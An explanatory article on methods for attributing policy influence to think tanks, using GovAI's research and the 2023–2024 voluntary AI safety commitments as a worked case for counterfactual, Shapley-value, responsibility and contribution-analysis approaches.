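# Methods for attributing policy influence to think tanks and research organizations

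## Think tanks, policy influence and the voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024

Attributing policy influence means working out whether a piece of research, or the organization behind it, changed what a government or company decided to do. Funders want to know this before they renew a grant, and research organizations have an incentive to give a flattering answer. Scholars have studied how officials use research since the 1970s, and most of their findings suggest that it is hard to trace a policy back to a single report.

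AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence, offers a recent case in which policy influence is hard to attribute. The leading AI companies made two sets of non-binding pledges, or voluntary commitments, through the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the same period, researchers at several institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published proposals on how such companies should handle risk. Some of the proposals resemble some of the pledges, but the resemblance alone does not show that one caused the other.

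### Think tanks and their neighbours

A think tank is an organization that produces policy research and tries to get decision-makers to act on it. Scholars disagree about which organizations qualify. *Think tanks and policy-making* (Pautz, 2020) describes one of the most influential definitions, by Kent Weaver and James McGann, which includes only non-profit research bodies with substantial autonomy from government, firms, interest groups and parties. In *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, Stone and Ladi (2017) prefer a wider definition because the narrow one suits Britain and America better than other places. Many Chinese institutes sit inside government, German parties have their own research foundations, and the Mitsubishi Research Institute in Japan makes a profit.

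Audiences know that a lobby group speaks for the interests of its members or clients. A think tank relies on people believing that its recommendations follow from analysis, so a reputation for independence is valuable to it. An organization can also use the think tank label to hide the interests it serves. Pautz cites disputes over alcohol pricing, tobacco and climate change in which think tanks misrepresented research or omitted findings in ways that suited their funders.

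Think tanks differ from university departments mostly in their audience. Academics write for other academics and can take years over a question, whereas think tank staff write for officials who are short of time. This seems to reduce their credibility somewhat. Pautz describes experimental work by Carey Doberstein in which policymakers rated think tank output as substantially less credible, and more ideological, than academic output. But universities now run policy centres of their own, and campaigning organizations such as Oxfam employ researchers, so the same proposal may reach a minister from several kinds of institution at once. People also move between these institutions. Stone and Ladi argue that a think tank's human capital lasts inside government more than its published papers do, so an assessor who reads only the papers could miss the main channel of influence.

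### Three uses of research

An official can use research without it changing anything. The standard way to classify how officials use research comes from the American scholar Carol Weiss. *What does it mean to ‘use evidence’?* (Pearson and Smith, 2020) credits her with beginning to distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

Instrumental use is the direct application of findings to a decision. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of the American census, whose results a formula converts into each state's share of seats in Congress. Such cases are uncommon. According to AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss thought that when a study does affect a decision directly, the decision is usually narrow and low-level. This limit matters less for think tanks' influence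 on the AI commitments, because a clause about how to test a model is a fairly narrow decision.

Conceptual use, which Weiss calls enlightenment, is a change in how policymakers understand a problem or in the options that occur to them. Stone and Ladi describe free-market think tanks, such as the Heritage Foundation in Washington and the Adam Smith Institute in London, as key actors in the shift from Keynesian economic policy to neoliberal principles. A shift on that scale takes years of argument by many people, so no single report could account for it.

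In symbolic use, officials invoke research to justify a course they have already chosen, or to put off choosing one. Pautz gives the example of Germany, where around the turn of the century the government brought the Bertelsmann Foundation, a think tank, into its talks with unions and employers on unemployment. The foundation was meant to "sober up" the debate by comparing Germany's performance with that of other countries. In Pautz's reading, this made contested labour market reforms look like neutral findings and made the unions look dogmatic for opposing them.

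The terms are not quite settled. The National Research Council lists tactical use (calling on research to support or attack a proposal) separately from symbolic use, while the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats the two as one. The National Research Council also concluded that the categories blur in practice and that officials themselves probably cannot distinguish sharply between them when explaining how they used a piece of knowledge. Some use research without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation mentions a school district that adopts a curriculum, unaware of the research behind it.

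A claim of influence depends on what would have happened had the research not existed or not been delivered. If a company had already decided to hire outside testers and then cited a paper in support, the citation would be real, but the company would have made the same decision without the paper. Conceptual use, by contrast, may alter a decision while leaving hardly any trace.

### The three documents

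On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official fact sheet, of which there is a copy in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, gives some of the background. Biden and Vice President Harris had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and the administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments. The full text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It contains eight provisions, a provision being one separable undertaking. The companies promised to:

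1. test models by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its failures, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities;
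5. develop watermarks or other means of identifying AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what uses suit them;
7. prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The provisions vary considerably in detail. In the first, the companies agreed to give significant attention to five areas, including weapons development and the capacity of models to copy themselves, whereas the last two are little more than statements of good intent. The scope is also narrower than the publicity suggested. Provisions that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so no released model fell under these provisions on the day of the announcement.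 According to the fact sheet, the companies would test systems "before their release", but the first provision refers to "all major public releases of new models within scope", so the full text is a better source for tracing a provision's origin.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that they had not settled who would audit them or hold them to account. Eight more companies made the same pledges on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

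Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked several companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October, it released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) as a companion to those policies. The document, which nobody signed, is an overview of practices that safety policies for "frontier" AI (the most capable general-purpose models) might include. In a press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government named the six companies that had published policies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) and stressed that the processes were not government policy that anyone had to enact.

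The UK government had asked the companies about nine areas. The first was responsible capability scaling, a framework for managing risk as companies build more capable systems. The eight White House provisions include no such framework.

The British and South Korean governments announced the third document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has sixteen signatories. All seven companies from the July 2023 announcement signed, as did Cohere and IBM from the September round. The other seven were xAI, Zhipu.ai, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more had joined by February 2025, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai.

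These companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and state what the company would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The wording on outside scrutiny is much softer. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks.

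The Seoul preamble also lists all eight White House provisions as current best practices, in the same order and largely in the same words. The White House text is therefore the obvious immediate source for those eight. To claim credit for one of them, a research institute has to show that it influenced either the 2023 drafting or the later decision to reuse the list.

The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments. Both sets of pledges are voluntary, and outsiders checking compliance depend largely on what the companies choose to publish.

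### GovAI

GovAI dates its mission to 2016 and separated from the University of Oxford in 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, it then operated under a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, and planned to become independent in Britain and the United States during 2024. Its largest funder up to that point was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced plans for a larger presence in Washington. Its staff publish research on subjects such as the regulation of frontier models and the use of computing hardware as a policy lever, run fellowships for people entering the field, and advise governments directly. In 2023 GovAI wrote memos for British officials and supported the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology through secondments. Its former staff and fellows have joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's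 AI Safety Institute. Any influence GovAI had may therefore have come through people working in government and AI companies, but its statements about its own impact need a separate audit.

### The attribution problem

Attributing an outcome to an actor means claiming that the actor caused it, or caused a stated share of it. Contribution is a weaker claim that the actor was one of several causes, with no share stated. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, explains that attribution is hard to support because many actors and factors shape a policy, research takes a long time to have an effect, and evaluators rarely have an acceptable counterfactual to compare with what happened.

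All of this applies to the AI commitments. The White House text alone involved seven companies with their own safety staff, several parts of the American government and twenty foreign governments. Academics, journalists and campaigners were also pressing their views on AI at the time.

Delays between research and policy also make influence easy to misattribute. Siar cites an estimate that research takes 17 years on average to reach policy and practice, and describes "knowledge creep", the gradual effect of many related studies on how officials think. Yet only about two months passed between the chief executives' visit to the White House and the July announcement. Papers published in those months are the easiest to credit because of their timing, but the ideas that mattered may have been circulating in companies and ministries for years.

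Officials and companies also settled the wording in private, and the published commitments do not list drafters or sources. The UK government came closest to acknowledging contributors when it described its October paper as consolidating the thinking of "research institutes and academia, companies and civil society", a description that covers nearly everyone who could have claimed a part.

There is also no control group. There was only one White House negotiation in the summer of 2023, and nobody can rerun it to see how it would have gone without GovAI's papers. The three documents cannot serve as controls for one another, because many of the same companies were involved each time and the drafters at Seoul reused the White House list.

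## Stating a claim of influence so that it can be tested

The claim that GovAI influenced AI policy is hard to refute, because almost any meeting, citation or similarity in wording would support it and no single finding would count heavily against it. An assessor should narrow the claim before collecting evidence, to avoid fitting it to whatever turns up.

### Narrowing the claim

The versions below refer to a real survey of expert opinion on AI safety practices, which GovAI published in May 2023. The official and the e-mail are hypothetical.

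1. GovAI's research influenced the White House commitments of July 2023.
2. GovAI's research is the reason that the first provision covers red-teaming by outsiders as well as by a company's own staff.
3. GovAI's survey of May 2023 is the reason that the first provision covers outsiders.
4. In early June 2023 the survey's authors e-mailed it to an official who was drafting the commitments. Because of the survey, the official added outsiders to a draft that had covered only a company's own staff.

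The first version leaves out the British and Seoul documents, and the second identifies a clause whose earlier drafts may still exist. The third adds a publication date, so an April draft that already mentioned outsiders would count against the claim. With the fourth, an assessor knows whom to interview, which mailbox to search and which two drafts to compare.

In a worked example, the consultancy Itad (2018) similarly narrowed a claim about CDC, a British development finance institution that had helped to start an African forestry fund. The initial claim was that CDC's robust approach and strong reputation had attracted other investors. Itad then named five investors and specified that CDC's money had attracted them by making forestry seem less risky. This mechanism could not be right if the five were already investing heavily in forestry. Itad also made a separate claim about whether CDC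 was the most important influence. This separation is worth copying because an assessor could show that an e-mail changed a clause without knowing how it compared with other influences.

A narrow claim can fail while a broader one is true. Perhaps nobody e-mailed the survey to the White House, but a former GovAI fellow working at one of the companies raised the idea there. The assessor should write a separate claim for each plausible route, then choose which to test. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) reports that two experienced evaluators, Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, warned that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal issues.

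Conceptual influence fits this format less well, because a gradual change in how officials think has no single recipient or date. The claim can still name a group and a period. For example, an assessor might test whether the officials working on the commitments came to see outside testing as normal between January and July 2023, and whether they had been reading GovAI's work.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

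Version four, that an undertaking exists because of the survey, is the most ambitious claim an institute could make, since the same idea might have come from the companies' own safety staff or any other group that favoured outside testing.

A more modest claim is that the survey led the companies to promise outside red-teaming sooner than they otherwise would have. In a post on On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organizations, the writer allows that a think tank might claim to have sped up a change that was coming anyway. The think tank can then take credit only for how much earlier the change came. If the companies would otherwise have first made their promise at Seoul, the survey brought it forward by ten months.

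Influence on wording is another separate claim. An institute might have had no effect on whether the companies promised red-teaming but still have caused self-copying to be included in the first provision's list of areas to test. Such claims are smaller but probably easier to check, because a distinctive phrase has fewer possible sources than a general idea.

Finally, research might lead more companies to accept a text without affecting its content. If a paper persuaded one of the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the evidence would be inside that company, not in the White House drafts.

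### What "caused" can mean

The simplest meaning is counterfactual dependence: without the survey, the clause would not exist, or would be later or different. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as a subtraction:

counterfactual impact = value of the world with the agent − value of the world without the agent

When the outcome is a clause that is either present or absent, an organization's influence is 1 if the clause would have been absent without its work and 0 if it would have been present anyway. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It fails under overdetermination, when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes two campers who each carelessly start a fire. The fires merge and destroy a lodge that either alone would have destroyed, so the but-for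 test would clear both campers.

Suppose that two institutes each send the drafter a report recommending outside red-teaming, and that either report alone would have been enough to produce the clause. Removing just one report would leave the clause in place, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, even though there would be no clause if neither had been sent.

It would be odd to conclude that neither report had any influence. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause. Legal scholars reach a similar result with the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each report passes because it was sufficient by itself. As Ferey and Dehez put it, a party can be unnecessary and still have contributed.

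The but-for test gives the same result in a slightly different case. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, which Billy's would have broken a moment later, so only Suzy's throw is a cause. Similarly, an official might add the clause after reading one report and receive the other the next day. To distinguish this from a case in which two reports worked together, an assessor needs to know what the official read and when, which is one reason to put a date in the claim.

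### Dividing the credit

Policy changes usually need a willing decision-maker as well as a proposal. Let A be the White House's decision to seek a pledge on outside testing, and let B and C be reports from two institutes, each with a usable proposal. The clause appears if A occurs along with either B or C. Ferey and Dehez describe a pollution case with the same structure. A pond's fish die once it holds more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each, so the first firm's discharge combined with either of the others is enough to kill the fish.

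Without A there is no clause, so A's counterfactual impact is 1. If either B or C were missing, the official would still have the other, so each of those reports scores 0.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing joint gains, divides the credit differently. For each order in which the three factors could be added, it assigns all the credit to the factor that completes the conditions for the clause. Each factor's share is its average credit across all the orders.

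| Order of arrival | Factor that completes the conditions |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the conditions in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Sempere finds the same split between an employer and two equally qualified applicants for one job. When two reports are each sufficient and nothing else is being considered, whichever comes first has the full effect and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. Sempere likewise divides the credit for calculus equally between Newton and Leibniz, although their counterfactual impacts are both 0 because each would have invented it without the other.

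The main advantage of Shapley values is that they always add up to the total impact, whereas counterfactual impacts may not. Sempere gives the example of a charity, a group that evaluates it, a philosopher who popularizes it and a donor, who are all needed to save one life. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of one life, which makes a total of four. Similarly, a funder that added up its grantees' claims of influence could count the same clause several times. Equivalent parties also get equal Shapley values, and a party that never makes a difference gets zero.

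But Shapley values only divide credit, and to calculate them an assessor must already know the causal structure, meaning the outcome for every possible combination of factors. With three factors there are seven combinations. Only the one with all three present actually occurred, and the other six are counterfactual. Whether either report alone would have been enough is usually what is in dispute, and calculating shares cannot settle it.

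The shares also depend on which parties the assessor counts and how the assessor groups them. If five institutes had usable proposals, A's share would rise to 5/6 and each institute's would fall to 1/30. If the assessor treats B and C as a single party, "the research community", that party is as necessary as A and gets 1/2, compared with the 1/3 that B and C get in total when counted separately. In a hypothetical example from Sempere, a charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one party, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

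Sempere argues that organizations should also use Shapley values to choose projects. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units that needs all of them, or each complete a separate project worth 10. Someone maximizing counterfactual impact would join the shared project and claim 100, but the separate projects would produce 200 in total. This is a good reason not to reward organizations on counterfactual impact alone. It matters less when assessing whether a report changed a clause, because the assessor still needs to find out whether the clause would have been the same without the report.

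Chockler and Halpern offer a third measure, the degree of responsibility. For a factor that is a cause, it equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that factor. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, it is 1 for each member of the majority. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites research suggesting that people allocate responsibility in roughly this way.

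Under the definition, A has a degree of 1 for the clause. B becomes decisive if C is absent, which is one change, so B has a degree of 1/2, as does C.

| Measure | A: White House decision | B: first report | C: second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The institute behind report B could therefore report its influence as zero, one sixth or one half without getting any fact wrong. A figure for influence means little unless its author names the measure. Degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1, so they are not shares.

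Chockler and Halpern's definition also assumes that the causal structure is known, but they note that probabilities can be assigned to different structures. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that B was the only report to reach the official and was necessary (responsibility 1), a 30% chance that both reports arrived and either would have been enough (responsibility 1/2), and a 50% chance that B had no effect (responsibility 0). The expected degree of responsibility is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. Publishing the three probabilities is better than publishing the average, because a 35% chance that B was necessary and a 65% chance that it had no effect would give the same average.

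### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for evaluating public programmes when an experiment is impractical. In *Contribution analysis* (2008), he describes how the evaluator checks the programme's theory of change (an account of how its activities should lead to the result) and considers other factors that might have produced that result.

Mayne was looking for what he called a contributory cause. According to a summary on MandE's *Making causal claims*, such a cause is neither necessary nor sufficient on its own, but is a necessary part of a package of factors that together were sufficient. Report B fits this description because A and B together are sufficient and A alone is not.

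The procedure has six steps, and an assessor could apply them to the claim about the survey as follows:

1. Set the causal question, which here is version four of the claim.
2. Write out the theory of change. The official receives the e-mail, reads the survey, decides that the draft should cover outsiders and revises it, and the companies accept the revision. Each link rests on assumptions, for instance that the official had the authority to change the text.
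3. Gather the evidence that already exists on each link.
4. Assemble it into a "contribution story" and look for the weak links and for other explanations.
5. Collect new evidence where the story is weakest.
6. Revise the story, and return to step four if doubts remain.

Itad lists four conditions for inferring a contribution: the theory of change is plausible, the activities took place as planned, the expected chain of events occurred, and the evaluator has examined other influences. For a research institute, the third condition is probably the hardest to meet, because the middle of the chain happens inside a government office.

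Itad also reports two criticisms. Johannes Schmitt and Derek Beach objected that evaluators often turn the causal process into a list of assumptions and never test it. Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce found too little guidance on how to collect and judge evidence, so readers cannot always tell why an evaluator called a contribution "significant" rather than "small". Evaluators have since tried to fix this with process tracing and explicit probabilities, including in a study of a policy change in Uganda.

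Mayne presented the method as an alternative to counterfactual reasoning, arguing that nobody can isolate a programme from its complex surroundings. He seems to have overstated the difference. If the survey was a necessary element of a package, the rest of the package would not have been enough without it. That is still a counterfactual claim, but a smaller one, because evaluators no longer have to show that no other package could have produced the clause.

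Contribution analysis does not naturally show what share of a result is due to an organization's work, though Nielsen and Lemire note that the people who commission evaluations keep asking for that share. Mayne thought evaluators often needed to rephrase the question. He also worked with Giel Ton and others on ways to estimate the size of a contribution, and they concluded that this was possible in some cases.

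### Is attribution worth attempting?

Some evaluators think the whole exercise is misguided. A post on On Think Tanks questions whether anyone could attribute 10%, 20% or 75% of a policy change to one actor, or even say when a policy process starts and ends. It cites the evaluator Fred Carden's view that the problem is a lack of data, which better methods would not supply. The On Think Tanks post on speeding up change adds that other organizations are usually making the same proposal, so the policymaker could have heard it elsewhere. The writer also regards contribution as partial attribution under another name, and quotes John Hamre, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, comparing claims of influence to a paternity dispute with several claimants and no DNA test.

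In that post, the writer argues that a think tank cannot claim its influence as its own because its researchers learned their skills at universities and its access depends on politicians. By that standard almost nothing would count as a cause, since every cause has causes of its own. The writer also points out that a policymaker who copies a proposal word for word still makes the decision. That is true, but an official can be fully answerable for a clause that would not exist without a report. Chockler and Halpern deliberately keep this kind of moral responsibility out of their causal definitions.

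The objection about other organizations is much stronger. It probably defeats most claims that a provision exists because of one institute, but is less of a problem for claims about timing or wording. Siar concludes that assessing influence is "doable" despite the missing counterfactual, provided that evaluators look at a body of research and do not give all the credit to one study. Carden's complaint about data is a reason to seek drafts and e-mails. If nobody will release them, a narrow claim may have to remain undecided.

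The sceptics also argue, fairly, that a single case of influence, however well documented, cannot show a donor whether supporting that think tank was good value for money.

In On Think Tanks' *Say it with confidence* (2025), an evaluator with two decades' experience recalls repeatedly telling clients that "attribution is a mirage". The evaluator then helped review the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a body at the World Health Organization. Dozens of people were interviewed, including ministers and senior researchers, and many named policies that they believed would not have happened without the Alliance. The evaluator now thinks that when a diverse group of informed insiders can say this with confidence, it counts as evidence of attribution. A colleague suggested that one credible source could be enough.

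*Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2019) takes nearly the opposite view, that stakeholders' opinions about a contribution are not central to establishing it. Itad warns that officials may exaggerate a report's impact because they want donor funding, and that an interview with one official who has no stake can be worth more than many with staff and beneficiaries. This warning matters for the Alliance because the successes interviewees named included careers that its grants and connections had helped. The review's writer also acknowledges that it was not an evaluation and did not have to meet an evaluation's standards.

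Insiders are better placed to answer some questions than others. A minister can usually say whether a briefing arrived before a decision and what changed in the text afterwards, but may never have had reason to find out whether somebody else would have supplied the same advice a week later.

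## Listing the rival explanations with a timeline and the multiple streams framework

An official who added outside red-teaming to a draft in June 2023 could have got the idea from GovAI's survey, a company, another institute or an older government document. An assessor who looks only for traces of the survey will probably find some, so it is better to list the rival explanations before looking for evidence. A timeline shows who had the idea and when. The multiple streams framework, a theory of how proposals reach the political agenda, helps identify causes that rarely appear in research papers, such as an election or a product launch.

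### Building the timeline

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, advises researchers to start with description, taking "good snapshots at a series of specific moments" before explaining what changed between them. For a provision, a snapshot records who was proposing the idea, which companies were already acting on it, and what the current draft contained.

The timeline therefore needs four kinds of entry: proposals, company practices, outside events and drafts. Each entry should have a date, a source for the date and a note of who had seen the document by then. A first outline for the White House commitments might look like this:

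| Date | Kind of entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Event | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | Company practice | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and reports that outside experts attacked it beforehand |
| 22 March | Event | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 4 May | Event | Company chiefs visit the White House, which announces a public red-teaming exercise |
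| May | Proposal | GovAI publishes its survey |
| 24 May | Proposal | "Model evaluation for extreme risks" appears |
| 30 May | Event | AI scientists and company chiefs sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 6 July | Proposal | "Frontier AI Regulation" appears |
| 21 July | Final text | Seven companies make the commitments |

The table contains no drafts, because officials and companies settled the wording in private, but it still complicates the claim about GovAI's survey. In the exercise announced on 4 May, several companies agreed to let people attack their models at DEF CON, a hacking conference, so the White House already favoured some testing by outsiders before the survey came out. The claim could still be true, because a one-off public event is different from a pledge to test each major model before release. The survey could also have had influence before publication, because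 the people who answered it, some of them staff at AI companies, had already seen its list of practices.

The date an idea first circulated usually matters more than its publication date, which is easier to find. Authors often send drafts to colleagues, officials and company staff weeks or months before publishing, so the publication date is only the latest date by which the idea was available. "Frontier AI Regulation" was discussed in draft before it came out on 6 July, 15 days before the commitments. According to a note in the paper, some of its authors contributed by attending a workshop on a draft. Several authors worked at companies that signed the commitments and would have known the argument before 6 July. This earlier exposure matters because 15 days looks too short for the paper to have shaped a text that seven companies had to approve.

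The provision should also be dated, using the first draft that contains it, which may have been written weeks before the announcement. A proposal that reached the drafter after that date could explain only a later change in the wording.

Often an assessor can establish only a range for each date. Suppose the survey reached the official between 1 and 9 June, and the clause was added between the drafts of 5 and 16 June. These ranges overlap, so the survey could have arrived before or after the clause was added. The assessor should record both ranges in the timeline and not pick the dates that suit the claim. If the official had certainly received the survey by 4 June, it would have arrived before the clause was added, although that alone would not show that the official had read it.

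Acknowledgements are an easy place to look for when a draft circulated, because authors often thank people who commented on it or attended a workshop. Version histories and the e-mails sent with drafts are better sources. The creation date in a file's properties is less reliable, since copying the file can reset it.

The timeline should also go back well before the paper under assessment, to the idea's earliest known appearance, and include the later versions the drafters were most likely to have seen.

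### How two explanations can be related

Evidence against one rival explanation counts in favour of the rest only if exactly one of them can be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that such cases are exceedingly rare in social science. Collier notes that Zaks adds three other relations to the mutually exclusive one: coincident, congruent and inclusive. An assessor could apply the four labels to claims about research influence as follows.

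- **Mutually exclusive** explanations cannot both be true. One account is that the official added outsiders to the draft because of GovAI's survey. Another is that the companies had put outsiders into the first draft, before the survey existed.
- **Coincident** explanations describe separate causes that both operated. The survey might have persuaded one official while OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4 persuaded another. Evidence that one of these happened says little about the other.
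- **Congruent** explanations are compatible and lead an assessor to expect much of the same evidence. If GovAI and a company's policy team both recommended outside testing for the same reasons, the finished clause fits either source equally well.
- **Inclusive** explanations fit inside one another. "The survey prompted the clause" could be part of a larger account in which researchers and company staff gradually made outside testing normal. Evidence for the larger account does not establish the survey's part in it.

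Whether a rival explanation is compatible with the claim depends on how the assessor words the claim. "The survey was one reason for the clause" can be true even if companies were already using outside testers, but "the clause would not exist without the survey" is false if a company was about to propose the same clause. If the assessor leaves the claim vague, a rival that conflicts with it can seem compatible.

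The relation between two explanations also affects how strongly evidence counts for or against each. Zaks reanalysed a study of the 1898 Fashoda crisis between Britain and France and showed that the same evidence can support different and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the analyst takes these relations into account. In the AI case, an e-mail showing that a company had suggested outside testing would refute the claim about GovAI if the two explanations were mutually exclusive, but would barely weaken it if they were coincident.

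Congruent explanations are the hardest to separate. Wang (2026) offers a partial solution, noting that outcomes of the same general type usually have different characteristic features when their causes differ. A clause from company practice would probably match what companies already did and leave out whatever they found expensive. A clause taken from a survey might share the survey's categories or its unusual choices of scope. This method will not help if the clause has no distinctive features.

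### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out the multiple streams framework in 1984, drawing on 240 interviews and documents about American health and transport policy. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, trace it to the "garbage can" model of decision-making in organizations, which other scholars had based on universities. In that model, people identify problems, develop solutions and make choices in more or less independent processes. Policymakers are short of time and can interpret any problem in several ways, so they seldom start with a problem and work methodically towards the best answer. Sometimes the solution exists first, and its supporters look for a problem to attach it to.

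Kingdon's first stream is the problem stream. Many conditions could count as problems, but few get policymakers' attention, and that attention soon moves elsewhere. People compete for it by pointing to striking events, statistics or the failings of existing programmes. An assessor should find out when officials began to treat the issue as urgent, and who had told them it was. If a product launch created the urgency, a research institute cannot take credit for it, although the institute may have affected how officials understood the launch.

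The policy stream contains the available solutions. Specialists propose ideas, revise one another's versions and combine them in what Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". An idea usually needs time to gain their acceptance, a process Kingdon called softening. It is more likely to survive if it looks technically feasible, affordable and consistent with their values. An assessor should collect every proposal that resembles the provision, including those from companies and government agencies, and check which were ready to use.

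The politics stream includes the national mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. Policymakers need both a motive and an opportunity to adopt a solution, and a change of government often provides both. The assessor should ask what the decision-makers wanted, what they could get approved, and whether they would have acted at that time without the research.

A policy window is a brief period when all three streams can come together, a process Kingdon called coupling. Policy entrepreneurs try to bring this about by developing a solution in advance, promoting it and waiting for a suitable problem. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", since they can be skilful and persistent but can't control when a window opens. Pautz places think tanks in this role because they can frame a problem, package research for busy officials and judge when the mood is right.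 But Pautz wonders whether they have the money to keep promoting an idea for as long as softening can take.

### Applying the streams to 2023

ChatGPT's release made people who had never followed AI aware of what large language models could do. Scholars call a striking event that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event." Whether the release counts as one depends on the definition, since some scholars require sudden harm, which the release did not cause.

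Two public appeals then described AI as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the March letter calling for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organized the May statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement. These appeals may help explain why governments acted quickly, but they are much less useful for explaining the content of the commitments. None of the eight White House provisions includes a pause, and the May statement proposed no specific measures.

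The policy stream already contained many proposals. GovAI's survey listed practices for AI companies, and in January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, had published a framework for managing AI risks. Some of the ideas were older than the field of AI governance. Security specialists had long been using red teams and paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities, so an AI institute that claimed credit for the fourth provision would have to rule out ordinary cybersecurity practice as its source.

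The White House wanted companies to act before Congress had passed a law on AI. A voluntary pledge needed no vote, and the administration could announce it while preparing an executive order. In Britain, the government had put off new AI legislation in its March 2023 white paper. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said in June that he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, and Downing Street needed the November summit to produce visible results. Requests for company safety policies suited both aims. The politics stream therefore explains much of why the commitments were voluntary, whatever the researchers had recommended.

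This case differs from ordinary legislation because each company could refuse to sign the agreement. Cairney and Jones mention research by Lober, who identified a distinctive process when governments form voluntary agreements with private companies. An assessor should therefore look at the companies' motives as well as the government's. The companies may have hoped to reassure the public or prevent stricter rules.

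Some policy windows are predictable. Cairney and Jones cite Howlett's study of Canada, which found that windows following routine events such as elections were far more common than random ones. The Seoul summit was also a scheduled event. Its date explains why companies made new promises in May 2024, so a paper published that spring should get no credit for the timing.

For the clause on outside red-teaming, the streams suggest at least these rivals to the claim about GovAI's survey:

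| Rival explanation | Stream | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies offered a practice they already used | Policy and politics | Earlier tests by outsiders; a company's proposed wording |
| Officials reused government ideas | Policy | Agency documents or plans that predate the survey |
| Security specialists carried over their usual methods | Policy | Drafters with a security background; security terms in early drafts |
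| Another institute supplied the proposal | Policy | Its paper in the drafter's files before the clause appeared |
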